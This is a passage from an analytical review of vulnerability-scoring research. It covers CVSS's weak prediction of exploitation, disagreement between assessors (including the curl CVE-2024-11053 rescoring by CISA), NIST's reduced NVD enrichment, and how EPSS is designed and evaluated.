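After audience questions at the Black Hat security conference, Allodi and Massacci reran the test under 16 combinations of controls and reported the results in an appendix. When they kept only programs that appeared in Symantec's records, the difference rose from 3.5 points to 8.5 for the whole NVD and from 10.5 to 33 for Exploit-DB, so the weak results came partly from attacks that Symantec was not looking for. When they matched each attacked vulnerability with another in the same product, the difference for the NVD was negative in all eight runs, falling as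 low as −20 points, which means that low-scoring vulnerabilities were attacked more often than high-scoring ones. They suspected that product names were a poor control, since a flaw in WebKit, for example, affects several browsers that use it. No combination of controls gave the score alone a difference above 8.5 points.

### CVSS rules against random choice

Jacobs and colleagues used a larger and later dataset of about 76,000 CVEs from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 4,183 had been used in attacks, according to sensors run by the security company Fortinet and several other sources. One of the researchers, Romanosky (2019), had helped create CVSS and had already presented the same CVSS figures at a US Federal Trade Commission conference. Kenna Security, a partner in the study, sold software for managing vulnerabilities and so stood to gain if CVSS did badly.

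They asked what would happen if a firm fixed everything at or above a given version 2 score:

| Scores to fix | Vulnerabilities to fix | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,686 | 6.2% | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| 9 or more | 11,477 | 15.2% | 48.7% | 17.8% |
| 8 or more | 21,990 | 29.1% | 63.6% | 12.1% |
| 7 or more | 34,530 | 45.7% | 74.3% | 9.0% |
| 6 or more | 38,674 | 51.2% | 76.6% | 8.3% |
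| 4 or more | 71,908 | 95.1% | 98.5% | 5.7% |

If a firm chose which vulnerabilities to fix at random, 5.5% of those it fixed would be exploited ones, and it would fix the same share of exploited vulnerabilities as of all vulnerabilities. The payment-card industry's threshold of 4.0 is barely better than chance, because it requires merchants to fix nearly everything. A threshold of 7 does better, but the firm would still fix some 31,000 vulnerabilities that no sensor detected being exploited. A threshold of 9 is more than three times as good as chance, but it misses half of the exploited vulnerabilities.

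Jacobs and colleagues contrasted their result for a threshold of 9 with Allodi and Massacci, whom they cited as finding that patching by CVSS score is no better than random, but the two datasets agree closely. In Allodi and Massacci's raw counts, 7,026 NVD vulnerabilities scored 9 or more, as did 612 of the attacked ones. A threshold of 9 would therefore have given 14% effort and 48% coverage, almost exactly what Jacobs and colleagues found with different sensors and later data. The studies reached different verdicts mainly because Allodi and Massacci used a threshold of 6.

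Severity scores do help predict exploitation, but mostly at the top of the scale. The figures from Jacobs and colleagues imply that attackers exploited about 1.7% of the vulnerabilities scoring below 4, 2.7% of those from 4.0 to 6.9, 4.6% of those from 7.0 to 8.9 and 17.8% of those from 9 up. A team therefore gains little by moving a 7.5 ahead of a 5.3, and most of the vulnerabilities in a typical queue score below 9. The exploitation rate was slightly higher for scores of 9.0 to 9.9 than for 10s.

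A better formula would not have made CVSS much better at predicting exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the CVSS data alone, including the separate grades for each metric, and let it combine them in whatever way best predicted exploitation. The model reached a coverage of 50.2% and an efficiency of 18.8%, for about the same effort as the simple threshold of 9. The formula's weights may be arbitrary, as critics say, but the grades contain little information about which flaws attackers will choose beyond what the score already captures.

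Some information from outside CVSS predicted attacks better than the scores did. Metasploit is a toolkit of packaged attacks that users can launch from a menu. Fixing only the 1,208 vulnerabilities with a Metasploit module had an efficiency of 63.2%, but coverage was just 18.2%. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't tell whether the modules' writers are good at spotting what attackers will use, or whether attackers use those flaws because the modules exist. Fixing everything in Exploit-DB gave about the same efficiency as fixing everything that scored 9 or higher, with less coverage. Waiting for public exploit code is risky, because only about half of the exploited vulnerabilities had any. With a model that used all the data, including the text of security advisories and how common each flaw was on corporate networks, 7,851 fixes covered 69% of the exploited vulnerabilities. Fixing everything that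 scored 7 or higher took 34,530 fixes to cover 74%.

### What attackers find worth the effort

The CVSS grades for how hard an attack is should matter most for a forecast, but they hardly varied in Allodi and Massacci's data. Nearly every vulnerability, attacked or not, had an exploitability score between 8 and 10. The damage grades separated the groups better. Total loss of both confidentiality and integrity applied to 52% of the vulnerabilities in Symantec's record and 20% of those in the NVD.

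In *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*, Allodi and Massacci (2017) argued that attackers weigh the work of an attack against its reward. Flaws of medium complexity and high impact made up 7.7% of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) but 32.5% of Symantec's record of exploited flaws. Flaws of medium complexity and lower impact made up 22.5% of the NVD but 6% of Symantec's record. When an attack was easy, attackers used flaws at every level of impact.

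The pattern could come from attackers making this trade-off, but it could also come from the kind of computer that Symantec mostly protected. Under version 2, analysts commonly rated a flaw's complexity Medium if the victim had to open a malicious web page, and such a flaw scored 9.3 if it gave the attacker full control of the machine. Exploit kits use this kind of flaw to infect home computers, so Symantec's customers would have encountered many such attacks even if attackers in general don't make the trade-off.

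Allodi and Massacci turned the pattern into a patching rule. They assigned numbers to the impact and complexity grades, multiplied the logarithm of one by the other, and told firms to fix any flaw that scored above 5. This is more arithmetic on grades, but it only sorts the nine combinations of impact and complexity into two groups. In effect, a firm following the rule ignores any flaw with low impact or high complexity. They tested the rule on a sample of 14,380 vulnerabilities and on records of attacks against a million computers between August 2009 and June 2012. It flagged 58% of the sample, while the payment-card threshold of 4 flagged 95%, and its risk reduction was slightly higher, at 26.8 points compared with 23.2.

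They described the rule as stopping attacks just as well as the payment-card threshold of 4. But they measured attacks stopped on a logarithmic scale, where the threshold reached 6.8 and the rule 6.7. That gap would mean the rule stopped about a fifth fewer attacks, though rounding makes the true figure uncertain. The rule also failed within some products. Among Windows flaws, its risk reduction was −52 points, so the flaws that firms would leave alone under the rule were much more likely to be attacked than those they would fix.

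### The defence that severity is not risk

Massacci told Dark Reading, in *Vulnerability Severity Scores Make For Poor Patching Priority, Researchers Find*, that ranking patches by CVSS is like taking a patient's temperature and sending anyone with a fever to the operating room. Defenders of CVSS could reply that a thermometer can be accurate even though it can't tell a surgeon whom to operate on. FIRST intends the base score to describe only the flaw itself, not attackers' choices. On this view, the studies tested CVSS on something it doesn't measure, and the fault lies with people who use the base score as if it were the whole system.

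This is a sound defence of CVSS as a measure of severity. A flaw that would let anyone take over a hospital's servers is severe even if nobody ever attacks it. The exploitation studies also leave out how much damage an attack would do. Jacobs and colleagues defined risk as threat alone, so in their figures a flaw that exposes a few files counts as much as one that gives an attacker the whole network. A firm that considered only the likelihood of attack could neglect a flaw that is unlikely to be attacked but would ruin the firm if it were.

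The defence works less well for the scores as people use them. In his doctoral thesis, Allodi points out that anyone who uses severity to estimate risk is assuming that all vulnerabilities are equally likely to be exploited. If they were, CVSS would rank them correctly by risk without predicting anything. But in Allodi and Massacci's data, the rate of attack ranged from 2% for ordinary vulnerabilities to 76% for those in exploit kits. With rates that far apart, sorting by severity will put many flaws that nobody attacks ahead of flaws that attackers are using.

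Security teams that sorted vulnerabilities by base score were often doing what an authority had told them to do, so the misuse can't be blamed only on careless users. Despite the NVD's warning, NIST guidance that Allodi and Massacci quote told organisations to use base scores "to assist in prioritizing the remediation" of flaws. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to patch critical vulnerabilities within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30, and the payment-card industry had its own threshold.

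Even specialists have mistaken CVSS for a measure of risk. Allodi and Massacci's 2012 paper described it as built around likelihood times impact, but a year later they wrote that it wasn't designed to measure risk. In 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* argued that 13 vulnerabilities should all have scored above 9 because attackers were exploiting them, even though a base score can't take exploitation into account.

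Defenders also say that users should fill in the remaining metrics, as Cisco advises. None of these studies tested scores that firms had adjusted for their own networks, so they can't show that the full CVSS system fails. But the threat metrics record only known attacks and attack code, so a score that includes them doesn't forecast the next attack. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits told Dark Reading that it is hard to make a CVSS score relevant without knowing what the attacker might want, and a small firm may not know that.

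In the same article, Wolfgang Kandek of Qualys, a vulnerability-management company, said that sophisticated customers can break down the CVSS values and decide for themselves, but that for most companies "the straight score is a good measure". The evidence partly supports him. A small firm with no other information does far better by fixing its 9s and 10s first than by picking at random. The scores help it much less with vulnerabilities rated below 9, which make up about half of those exploited. Dark Reading noted that Qualys didn't use CVSS to rate severity in its own service.

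### What the attack records leave out

All these results depend on what sensors detect. An intrusion detector usually recognises an attack by its signature, a pattern that someone wrote after studying the flaw. Without a signature, the attack goes undetected and the vulnerability counts as unexploited. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this and also leave out zero-days, which attackers use before the flaw is publicly known. If security companies write signatures for high-scoring flaws first, their records will make CVSS look like a better predictor than it is, and none of these studies checks for this bias.

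The sensors also cover only some kinds of computers. Allodi and Massacci warn that Symantec's records mainly show attacks on home computers, which are rarely targeted individually. The exploit kits they listed attacked only consumer programs on Windows. A power company has reason to fear a different kind of attacker, so its list of dangerous flaws might be quite different.

Estimates of the base rate, the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited, vary between studies. Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found that 5.5% were exploited and cited an earlier estimate of 1.4%. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* put the share at 2%. Estimates for the CVSS rules vary too. In *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019), fixing everything that scored 7 or more had a coverage of about 45–65% and an efficiency of 5–7%, both lower than in the 2020 paper. *Exploit Prediction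 Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced a rival score, found that a threshold of 9 had a coverage of only 25% in its sample. Comparing a rule with random picking is more reliable than using any single percentage, because a change in the base rate affects both.

Most of the studies also measure only whether a vulnerability was exploited, not how often. Of the 408 vulnerabilities in the attack records that Allodi and Massacci used in 2017, half drew about 50 attacks or fewer in three years, while some drew hundreds of thousands. They cite earlier work by Allodi in which, for some types of software, as few as 5% of attacked vulnerabilities accounted for 95% of the risk. A rule that catches half of exploited vulnerabilities might therefore stop nearly all the attacks or hardly any.

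Effort is also a rough measure. Jacobs and colleagues count each vulnerability once, as though one firm had every flaw on the list. In practice, a vendor often fixes many flaws with a single patch, and one flaw may be present on ten machines or ten thousand.

Finally, the main studies use old data, with only version 2 scores and vulnerabilities from 2018 or earlier. Version 3 changed many scores, including Heartbleed's, so a threshold of 7 or 9 no longer selects the same flaws. The black market may have changed since then. The studies also take each published score as given. If another analyst would have graded the same flaw differently, inconsistent grading explains some of the apparent weakness in prediction.

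## Do different assessors give the same vulnerability the same score?

A measurement is reliable if different people who measure the same thing get the same result. FIRST wants CVSS to be reliable in this sense. The version 3.1 specification describes scoring as "agnostic to the individual and their organization", so a vendor, a government analyst and an outside researcher should all give the same flaw the same score.

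Unreliable scores also predict exploitation badly. Suppose that analysts at the invented company in the previous section misapply its rule to one vulnerability in five, at random, either flagging one they should pass over or passing over one they should flag. Applied correctly, the rule flagged 400 of the 500 exploited vulnerabilities and 1,900 others. With these errors, the analysts flag 340 of the exploited vulnerabilities and 3,040 others. Efficiency falls from 17% to 10%, so the rule is twice as good as chance instead of 3.5 times as good. Two such analysts working separately would agree on 68% of the vulnerabilities. If they misapplied the rule half the time, they would do no better than chance, however good the rule was.

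Statisticians have a general form of this limit, which assumes that each score is a true value plus a random error. They measure reliability as the correlation between two assessors' scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. One assessor's scores can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 caps the correlation at 0.7.

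### Students and professionals

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, who had compared CVSS scores with records of attacks, also studied how people assign the scores. With two other researchers, they gave 73 people 90 minutes to grade 30 vulnerabilities under CVSS version 3 (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*). The participants were 35 master's students in computer science with no security training, 19 master's students with three or four years of security training, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field but no university training in security.

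All the participants attended the same introductory seminar, and none had scored with version 3 before. The researchers drew the vulnerabilities at random from 100 that the CVSS committee had used to design the standard. Participants saw only each CVE's short description and a summary of the metrics. The researchers counted a grade as wrong if it differed from the committee's. They left out Scope because even the system's designers found it hard to grade.

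One of the flaws was in a Windows program for editing fax cover pages. The committee's grades give it a score of 7.8, if the damage stays within that program. The researchers published the answers of one randomly chosen person from each group. The computer science student reported being confident but got all seven grades wrong, which gives a score of 5.0. The security student and the professional each got one grade wrong, and their answers give scores of 7.3 and 8.4.

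On the hardest metrics, between 30% and 60% of grades were wrong, depending on the group. Most were wrong by a single step, such as Low instead of High, and Allodi and colleagues judged the resulting scores only marginally off. But a single step can change a score substantially, by 2.2 points in Heartbleed's case.

The table shows how training changed the odds of a wrong grade. A value of 1 means the same odds as for untrained students, and 0.5 means half those odds. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

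| Metric | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.70* | 0.58 |
| Attack complexity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Privileges required | 0.75* | 0.72 |
| User interaction | 1.05* | 0.36 |
| Confidentiality | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Integrity | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Availability | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Training helped most with judging damage. The professionals did clearly better than the security students only on user interaction, perhaps because they had seen more attacks that trick a victim into clicking. Among the 13 professionals who described their backgrounds, each extra year of experience cut the odds of error by 20% for privileges and 14% for user interaction, but made no clear difference to the other five metrics. Knowledge of attack techniques roughly halved the odds of error for attack vector and attack complexity. These figures are rough because the group was so small.

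The experiment was harder than real scoring in some ways, because working analysts can look beyond a short description and have usually used the system before. It also measured agreement with the committee, whose own members disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs they ranked for NIST.

### People who score for a living

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreements that inexperience can't explain. The researchers surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS at the time and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four of eight flaws under version 3.1. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced scorers had told them cause arguments.

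Participants agreed least about Scope. For each of the five vulnerabilities tested on it, about 60% said that the damage stayed within one component and 40% said that it spread. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." One of the five vulnerabilities let someone with an administrator's password send their own commands to a database in Cisco software. The NVD's grades give this flaw a score of 7.2 (High), and changing Scope alone raises it to 9.1 (Critical). A disagreement about Scope alone would therefore determine whether Determinate Systems, which sets fixed repair deadlines by severity, has 15 days to repair the flaw or 7.

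Another flaw let an attacker plant a malicious script on a web page, where it would run in the browser of anyone who visited. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as user interaction, but only 58% of participants graded it that way. For a malicious PDF that attacks the reader's copy of Adobe Acrobat, about 60% gave the official answer, a local attack, and 40% called it a network attack. A similar PDF opened in Google Chrome officially counts as a network attack, and 30% of participants got that wrong.

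Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one of the two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band, 27 of them higher and 24 lower. This even split looks more like noise than like people learning something in the meantime.

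These results probably overstate how much assessors disagree about an average flaw, because the researchers picked cases known to cause trouble. Two of the eight cases involved a missing precaution, which some participants didn't consider a vulnerability. But the sample also included the two kinds of software weakness ranked most dangerous on the official 2022 list, so the disagreement isn't limited to unusual cases.

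Years of experience made no difference to how often participants matched the official answers. Consulting the CVSS documents while scoring helped, but only about a quarter of participants did so, and 30% had never read them. Better guidance might therefore improve agreement. Version 4.0 has also replaced Scope with separate grades for damage to other systems, though neither study tested that version. One participant claimed that an attack needed physical access because that produced the low score the flaw seemed to deserve.

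### The curl case

curl is a free program and software library for moving data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. In *CVSS is dead to us*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains why the project doesn't use CVSS. Nobody can know how all those copies are set up, so the security team rates each flaw Low, Medium, High or Critical from its own knowledge of the code and how people use it. curl is its own CVE Numbering Authority, and it publishes its records without a CVSS score.

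The CVE Program allows the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to add information to other organisations' records, and CISA fills in missing scores. In late 2024, it gave CVE-2024-11053, a flaw in curl, a score of 9.1, which is Critical. The curl team had rated the flaw Low because it arises only in special circumstances. After CISA's score appeared, security websites reported a critical flaw in curl, whose team hadn't announced one since 2013. Vulnerability scanners, which check the software on a machine against the list of CVEs and raise an alarm above a certain score, also began to pick up the 9.1.

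Stenberg heard about it from friends. CISA keeps its additions in a public repository where anyone can propose a change, so he spent part of a Sunday afternoon asking the agency to lower the score to 5.3 at most, a figure he had managed to get from the calculator. Within 90 minutes, CISA changed the score to 3.4 without explanation, which put the flaw in the Low band, where the curl team had originally placed it.

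The change from 9.1 to 3.4 would extend the deadline from 7 days to 90 for a company with Determinate Systems' rules, and would let a merchant pass under the payment-card rule instead of failing. But some websites and scanners are slow to update, and Stenberg expected them to keep listing the curl bug as "critical" for a long time. He also describes users who delete parts of their operating system to silence a scanner, and others whose contracts require them to deal with alerts within a set number of days. CISA's mistake had almost no consequences for CISA, while the curl team had to deal with worried users.

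Several readers who replied to Stenberg blamed CISA's scoring rather than CVSS. A participant in the CVSS committee's discussions accepted that analysts sometimes make mistakes and said the committee was working on guidance for scoring a library separately on each platform. Stenberg replied that no single score could suit every environment. This is only his account, and it doesn't include CISA's reasons for either score, but the agency gave both scores to the same flaw under the same standard.

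### How often scorers disagree, and why

Disagreement between organisations is normal, even if a gap as large as curl's may not be. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the NVD's scores with those of the numbering authorities on about 44,000 CVEs that both had scored under version 3.1. The scores differed on 61% of them. (Rival scoring systems agree with CVSS no better than chance, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, but they set out to measure different things.)

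The studies that tested CVSS against real attacks mostly used the NVD's scores, which avoids differences between organisations but not the NVD's own inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues found 159 sets of Microsoft CVEs with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. The NVD gave different grades within 62 of these sets, and Microsoft did so within 75. Some of the flaws may really have differed, because vendors reuse standard descriptions. The researchers didn't link disagreement to attack records, so their study doesn't show how much inconsistent grading contributes to CVSS scores being weak predictors of attacks.

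Assessors can grade the same vulnerability differently and all be right. In 2019, a flaw in runC, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, let an attacker break out into the host machine. SUSE and Red Hat, which distribute versions of Linux, graded the attack as complex, while the NVD and a third distributor, Canonical, graded it as simple. Each may have been right about its own product, since some versions of Linux switch on extra protection by default. Zhang and colleagues also asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to grade it. The analysts said it required administrator privileges inside the container, which none of the four published sets of grades reflected.

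Scorers also have different incentives. A vendor has reason to prefer a low score, because a Critical flaw is embarrassing and customers will want it fixed quickly. AI developers who rate their own models face a similar temptation. The evidence that vendors score low for this reason is modest. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, with its baseline included, puts vendors about 0.3 points below the NVD. They report that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD when the two disagree, but that figure compares vendors with other numbering authorities. The model also puts security researchers who act as numbering authorities about two points below the NVD, though they have no product to protect. Much of the gap may therefore come from the NVD, whose analysts assume the worst when a description leaves something out.

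People who find bugs, by contrast, often benefit from higher scores. curl, for example, bases its rewards for reported flaws on its four severity levels, so a finder earns more for a High than for a Low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this incentive may explain why companies with such reward schemes disagree with the NVD unusually often about damage to integrity and availability. That is a guess, since the data cover only four of these companies and don't show that they give higher scores overall.

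A third party such as CISA has no product to protect and no reward to collect, but it usually knows the least about the software. It also has a reason to assume the worst, because people will blame it if it scores a flaw too low and an attack follows, but somebody else does the extra work if it scores a flaw too high.

### Losing the second score

In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own scores. According to The Hacker News (2026), its analysts now give priority to three groups of CVEs: those in the KEV catalog, the US government's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities; those in software the federal government uses; and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical, such as programs that run with special privileges. NIST marks the rest "Not Scheduled", along with its backlog of unanalysed CVEs from before March 2026, but anyone can email to ask for an analysis.

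Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the NVD can still add a second score when its analysts think the submitted one doesn't fit the flaw. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a flaw that a vendor has wrongly scored 3.1 is unlikely to attract attention. The security company VulnCheck counted about 10,000 CVEs from 2025 with no score at all.

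The second score, from the NVD, was often less informed than the first. One numbering authority told Zhang and colleagues that its peers' scores were more reliable than the NVD's, because the NVD handles too many CVEs to study each one closely. But the NVD scored every company's products in roughly the same way, and the industry had adopted CVSS because vendors' own ratings weren't comparable. By mid-2025, there were 458 numbering authorities in 40 countries, each with its own scoring habits. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a model that predicts CVSS grades from vulnerability descriptions and tested it on the grades of one authority, Wordfence, its accuracy on the user interaction metric fell by about 40%.

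Users also lose a warning when only one score is published. If a vendor gave a flaw 5.4 and the NVD gave it 8.8, a security team could see that the severity was in doubt and look into it. With only the 5.4, the team can't tell whether the score is disputed or everybody agrees on it.

Researchers lose a way to measure disagreement between assessors when the NVD scores fewer vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that scoring became more consistent after January 2025. Before then, 48% of numbering authorities typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric, and afterwards 16% did. But their count treats a CVE that the NVD never scored as an agreement, so measured agreement rises whenever the NVD scores less. Longer descriptions may explain part of the change, since the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%.

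In August 2026, NIST asked the public how it should use AI and automation in the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). An automated scorer could give the same description the same grades every time, which would make scores more reliable. But it would still be working from the description, and in the 12 cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, the two most common causes of disagreement were missing detail and vendors having information that the NVD lacked.

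## Do models of exploitation likelihood do better?

CVSS scores predict attacks poorly, so researchers including Sasha Romanosky, one of CVSS's creators, built a model to forecast attacks directly. Their Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes new EPSS scores every day for free. In *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, Mertens (2026) found that CVE-2026-23099 had a score of 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,600. About 95% of CVEs had a higher score that day.

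By the EPSS maintainers' measurements, defenders need far less effort to fix the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit if they prioritize by EPSS instead of CVSS. But EPSS has often rated flaws as unlikely to be exploited shortly before the US government listed them as exploited.

### A formula for a spreadsheet

The designers wanted the first version, which they presented in 2019, to run in a spreadsheet. It had 16 variables, such as the vendor's name and whether anyone had published code for an attack. The designers took about 25,000 CVEs and recorded which ones attackers had exploited within 12 months of publication. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to find the weights that best fitted those records. These are some of the weights in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*:

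| Variable | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.18 |
| Microsoft product | +2.44 |
| Apple product | −1.92 |
| Packaged, ready-to-use attack exists | +2.00 |
| Demonstration code exists | +1.50 |
| Attacker can run code | +0.57 |
| Attacker can be remote | +0.23 |
| Number of web references | +1.01 × ln(references + 1) |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−total). A Microsoft flaw that lets a remote attacker run code and has ten references gets a total of −6.18 + 2.44 + 0.57 + 0.23 + 2.42 = −0.52, which gives a probability of 37%. If somebody publishes demonstration code, the probability rises to 73%, and if a packaged attack also appears, it rises to 95%. The same flaw in an Apple product, with no attack code, would have a probability of less than 1%.

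This formula adds up weights, as CVSS does, but its total has a meaning, because it is the logarithm of the odds of exploitation. Adding a weight therefore multiplies the odds, and the attack records determine the size of each weight. The weights still reflect how the designers collected those records. The low weight for Apple may mean that attackers seldom attacked Apple products, or that the sensors rarely detected the attacks.

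In the designers' test, covering 63% of the exploited vulnerabilities took 2,773 fixes when everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more was fixed. The new formula covered the same share with 1,091 fixes.

### How the later versions work

FIRST began publishing daily scores in 2021, and the model has since changed four times:

| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 variables, machine learning, forecasts for 30 days instead of 12 months |
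| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 variables, more sources of attack data |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack data from malware and from detection software on individual computers |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better detection of published attack code, new calibration |

The forecast window changed to 30 days because users found that a 12-month forecast did little to help them choose what to fix in the next round of patches. The larger model did not fit in a spreadsheet, so firms could no longer use the model to score flaws that had no CVE yet.

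*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes EPSS version 3 in the most detail. For every CVE, the model's builders collected information such as the vendor, the flaw's age, the type of programming mistake, phrases in the description, published attack code and mentions on Twitter. They also used the separate CVSS grades as inputs. For about 73,000 older flaws that had only CVSS version 2 grades, another model predicted the version 3 grades, and it got all of a flaw's grades right about 75% of the time.

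The builders also had to label each day by whether anyone had tried to exploit the flaw. Four organisations, including Fortinet, supplied the data from sensors around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of those published. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw.

Version 3 learns from these data with boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts vulnerabilities by a series of questions, such as whether attack code is public, and assigns a number to each resulting group. A single tree forecasts poorly, so the method adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Version 3 repeats this 65 times. The trees can capture combinations that a simple sum misses, such as a phrase that matters only for certain vendors, but they make a flaw's score harder to explain. When the researchers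 estimated each input's influence, the number of references in the CVE record was the most important single variable, and published attack code was the most important group of variables.

Finally, the builders check the model's calibration, meaning whether its probabilities match what happens. If the model is calibrated, attackers go after about 100 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 0.10. Jacobs and colleagues compared version 3's forecasts for December 2022 with the attacks that sensors recorded that month, and the two matched closely across the range. They also reported a Brier score of 0.0162. This is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, so lower is better. Low scores are easy to get when attacks are rare. Sensors detected attempts on almost 8,000 of about 192,000 CVEs that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw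 the same 4% would have scored about 0.040. Version 3's score was around 60% lower than that.

Unlike CVSS scores, calibrated probabilities also let us calculate the chance that at least one of several flaws will be attacked. If a server has ten flaws, each with a 5% chance of attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### The maintainers' measurements

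The usual comparison looks at effort, the share of all vulnerabilities that a rule flags, along with coverage and efficiency, the share of exploited vulnerabilities it catches and the share of its flags that prove right. For the release of version 4 in March 2025, Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* applied two rules to about 239,000 CVEs and counted the attacks over the following 30 days:

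| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix everything above an EPSS threshold with similar coverage | About 6% | About 75% | 47% |

A firm would make about 121,000 fixes if it fixed every CVE on the CVSS list, and about 14,000 if it used EPSS. The CVSS rule did about 1.5 times as well as chance and the EPSS rule about 12 times as well. The CVSS result has hardly changed since. For January to May 2026, Empirical Security's *Performance* reports 50.5% effort, 76.8% coverage and 5.1% efficiency for the CVSS rule.

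Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with version 4 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the others. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, a gain of 23%.

These figures can't be compared directly with those for earlier versions, because the months, the attack records and the number of CVEs all differ, and a high score is harder to reach when a smaller share of vulnerabilities is exploited. Version 5's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is worse than version 3, a model three years older, for which Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.78 on what appears to be the same kind of measure. Only comparisons on the same data mean much. In version 3's test, version 1 scored 0.30, version 2 scored 0.43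 and the CVSS base score got 0.05, barely above the 0.04 expected from chance.

The people who build EPSS produced all of these figures. Empirical Security generates the scores that FIRST publishes, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, and sells a more detailed model of its own, so it has a commercial reason to make forecasting look good. Outsiders can download every past EPSS score, but they can't easily repeat the test because the attack records are private.

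The design of the tests also favours EPSS. The same kinds of sensor provide both the training data and the outcomes, so if EPSS forecasts no attack on a flaw and the sensors can't detect attacks on it, the forecast counts as correct. CVSS doesn't have this advantage. Version 3's test month came after the training period, but most of the vulnerabilities were the same in both. Of the 12,243 CVEs that sensors had ever detected attacks on, almost 8,000 drew attempts in December 2022 alone, so many of them must have been under attack for months or years. Forecasting that such an attack will continue is much easier than forecasting a new one.

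None of this is likely to erase a gap as large as 12 to 1.5, but it does mean that the figures measure how well EPSS predicts which flaws, including old ones, its sensors will detect attacks on next month.

### A test with the government's list

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, the 2025 study by Viktoria Koscinski and four colleagues, is much less favourable. They scored 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024 under four systems: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that outputs an action) and the Exploitability Index, an academic model that estimates likelihood from a flaw's description and the product's history.

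They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. To compare CVSS with EPSS, they divided each scale into ten equal bands and checked whether each flaw fell in the same band on both. More than half of the flaws had CVSS scores of 7 or higher, while EPSS gave most of them probabilities near zero, so the two systems could seldom agree by this method, even if they ranked the flaws in the same order. When the researchers compared how the two systems ranked the flaws, they found a weak to moderate correlation.

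Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalog, the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more. EPSS scored nine below 0.1 and only one high, and had no score for the other three. The researchers concluded that CVSS more consistently gave exploited flaws high scores.

CVSS rated more than half of the 600 flaws at 7 or more, so about seven of the 13 would have landed there by chance. Twelve did, but a team would have had to fix over 300 flaws to catch them. EPSS put only four flaws in its top three occupied bands, and one of those four was in the KEV catalog. EPSS would therefore have been more useful than CVSS to a team with time for four fixes, but less useful to a team that had to catch nearly everything. All the EPSS scores came from 9 July 2024, the day Microsoft disclosed the last batch of flaws, which probably explains why 142 of the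 600 had no score.

The more important test covered all 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalog at the time. For each one, the researchers looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month from May 2021 until the government listed the flaw. Only 244 (19.9%) ever reached 0.5, and 275 (22.4%) had no score before listing. The researchers concluded that EPSS may not reliably predict exploitation.

The threshold of 0.5 makes this result look worse than it is, because attacks are rare. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 10,000 vulnerabilities as follows:

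| Score | Vulnerabilities | Attacked in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 900 | 90 |
| 0.015 | 9,000 | 135 |
| Total | 10,000 | 285 |

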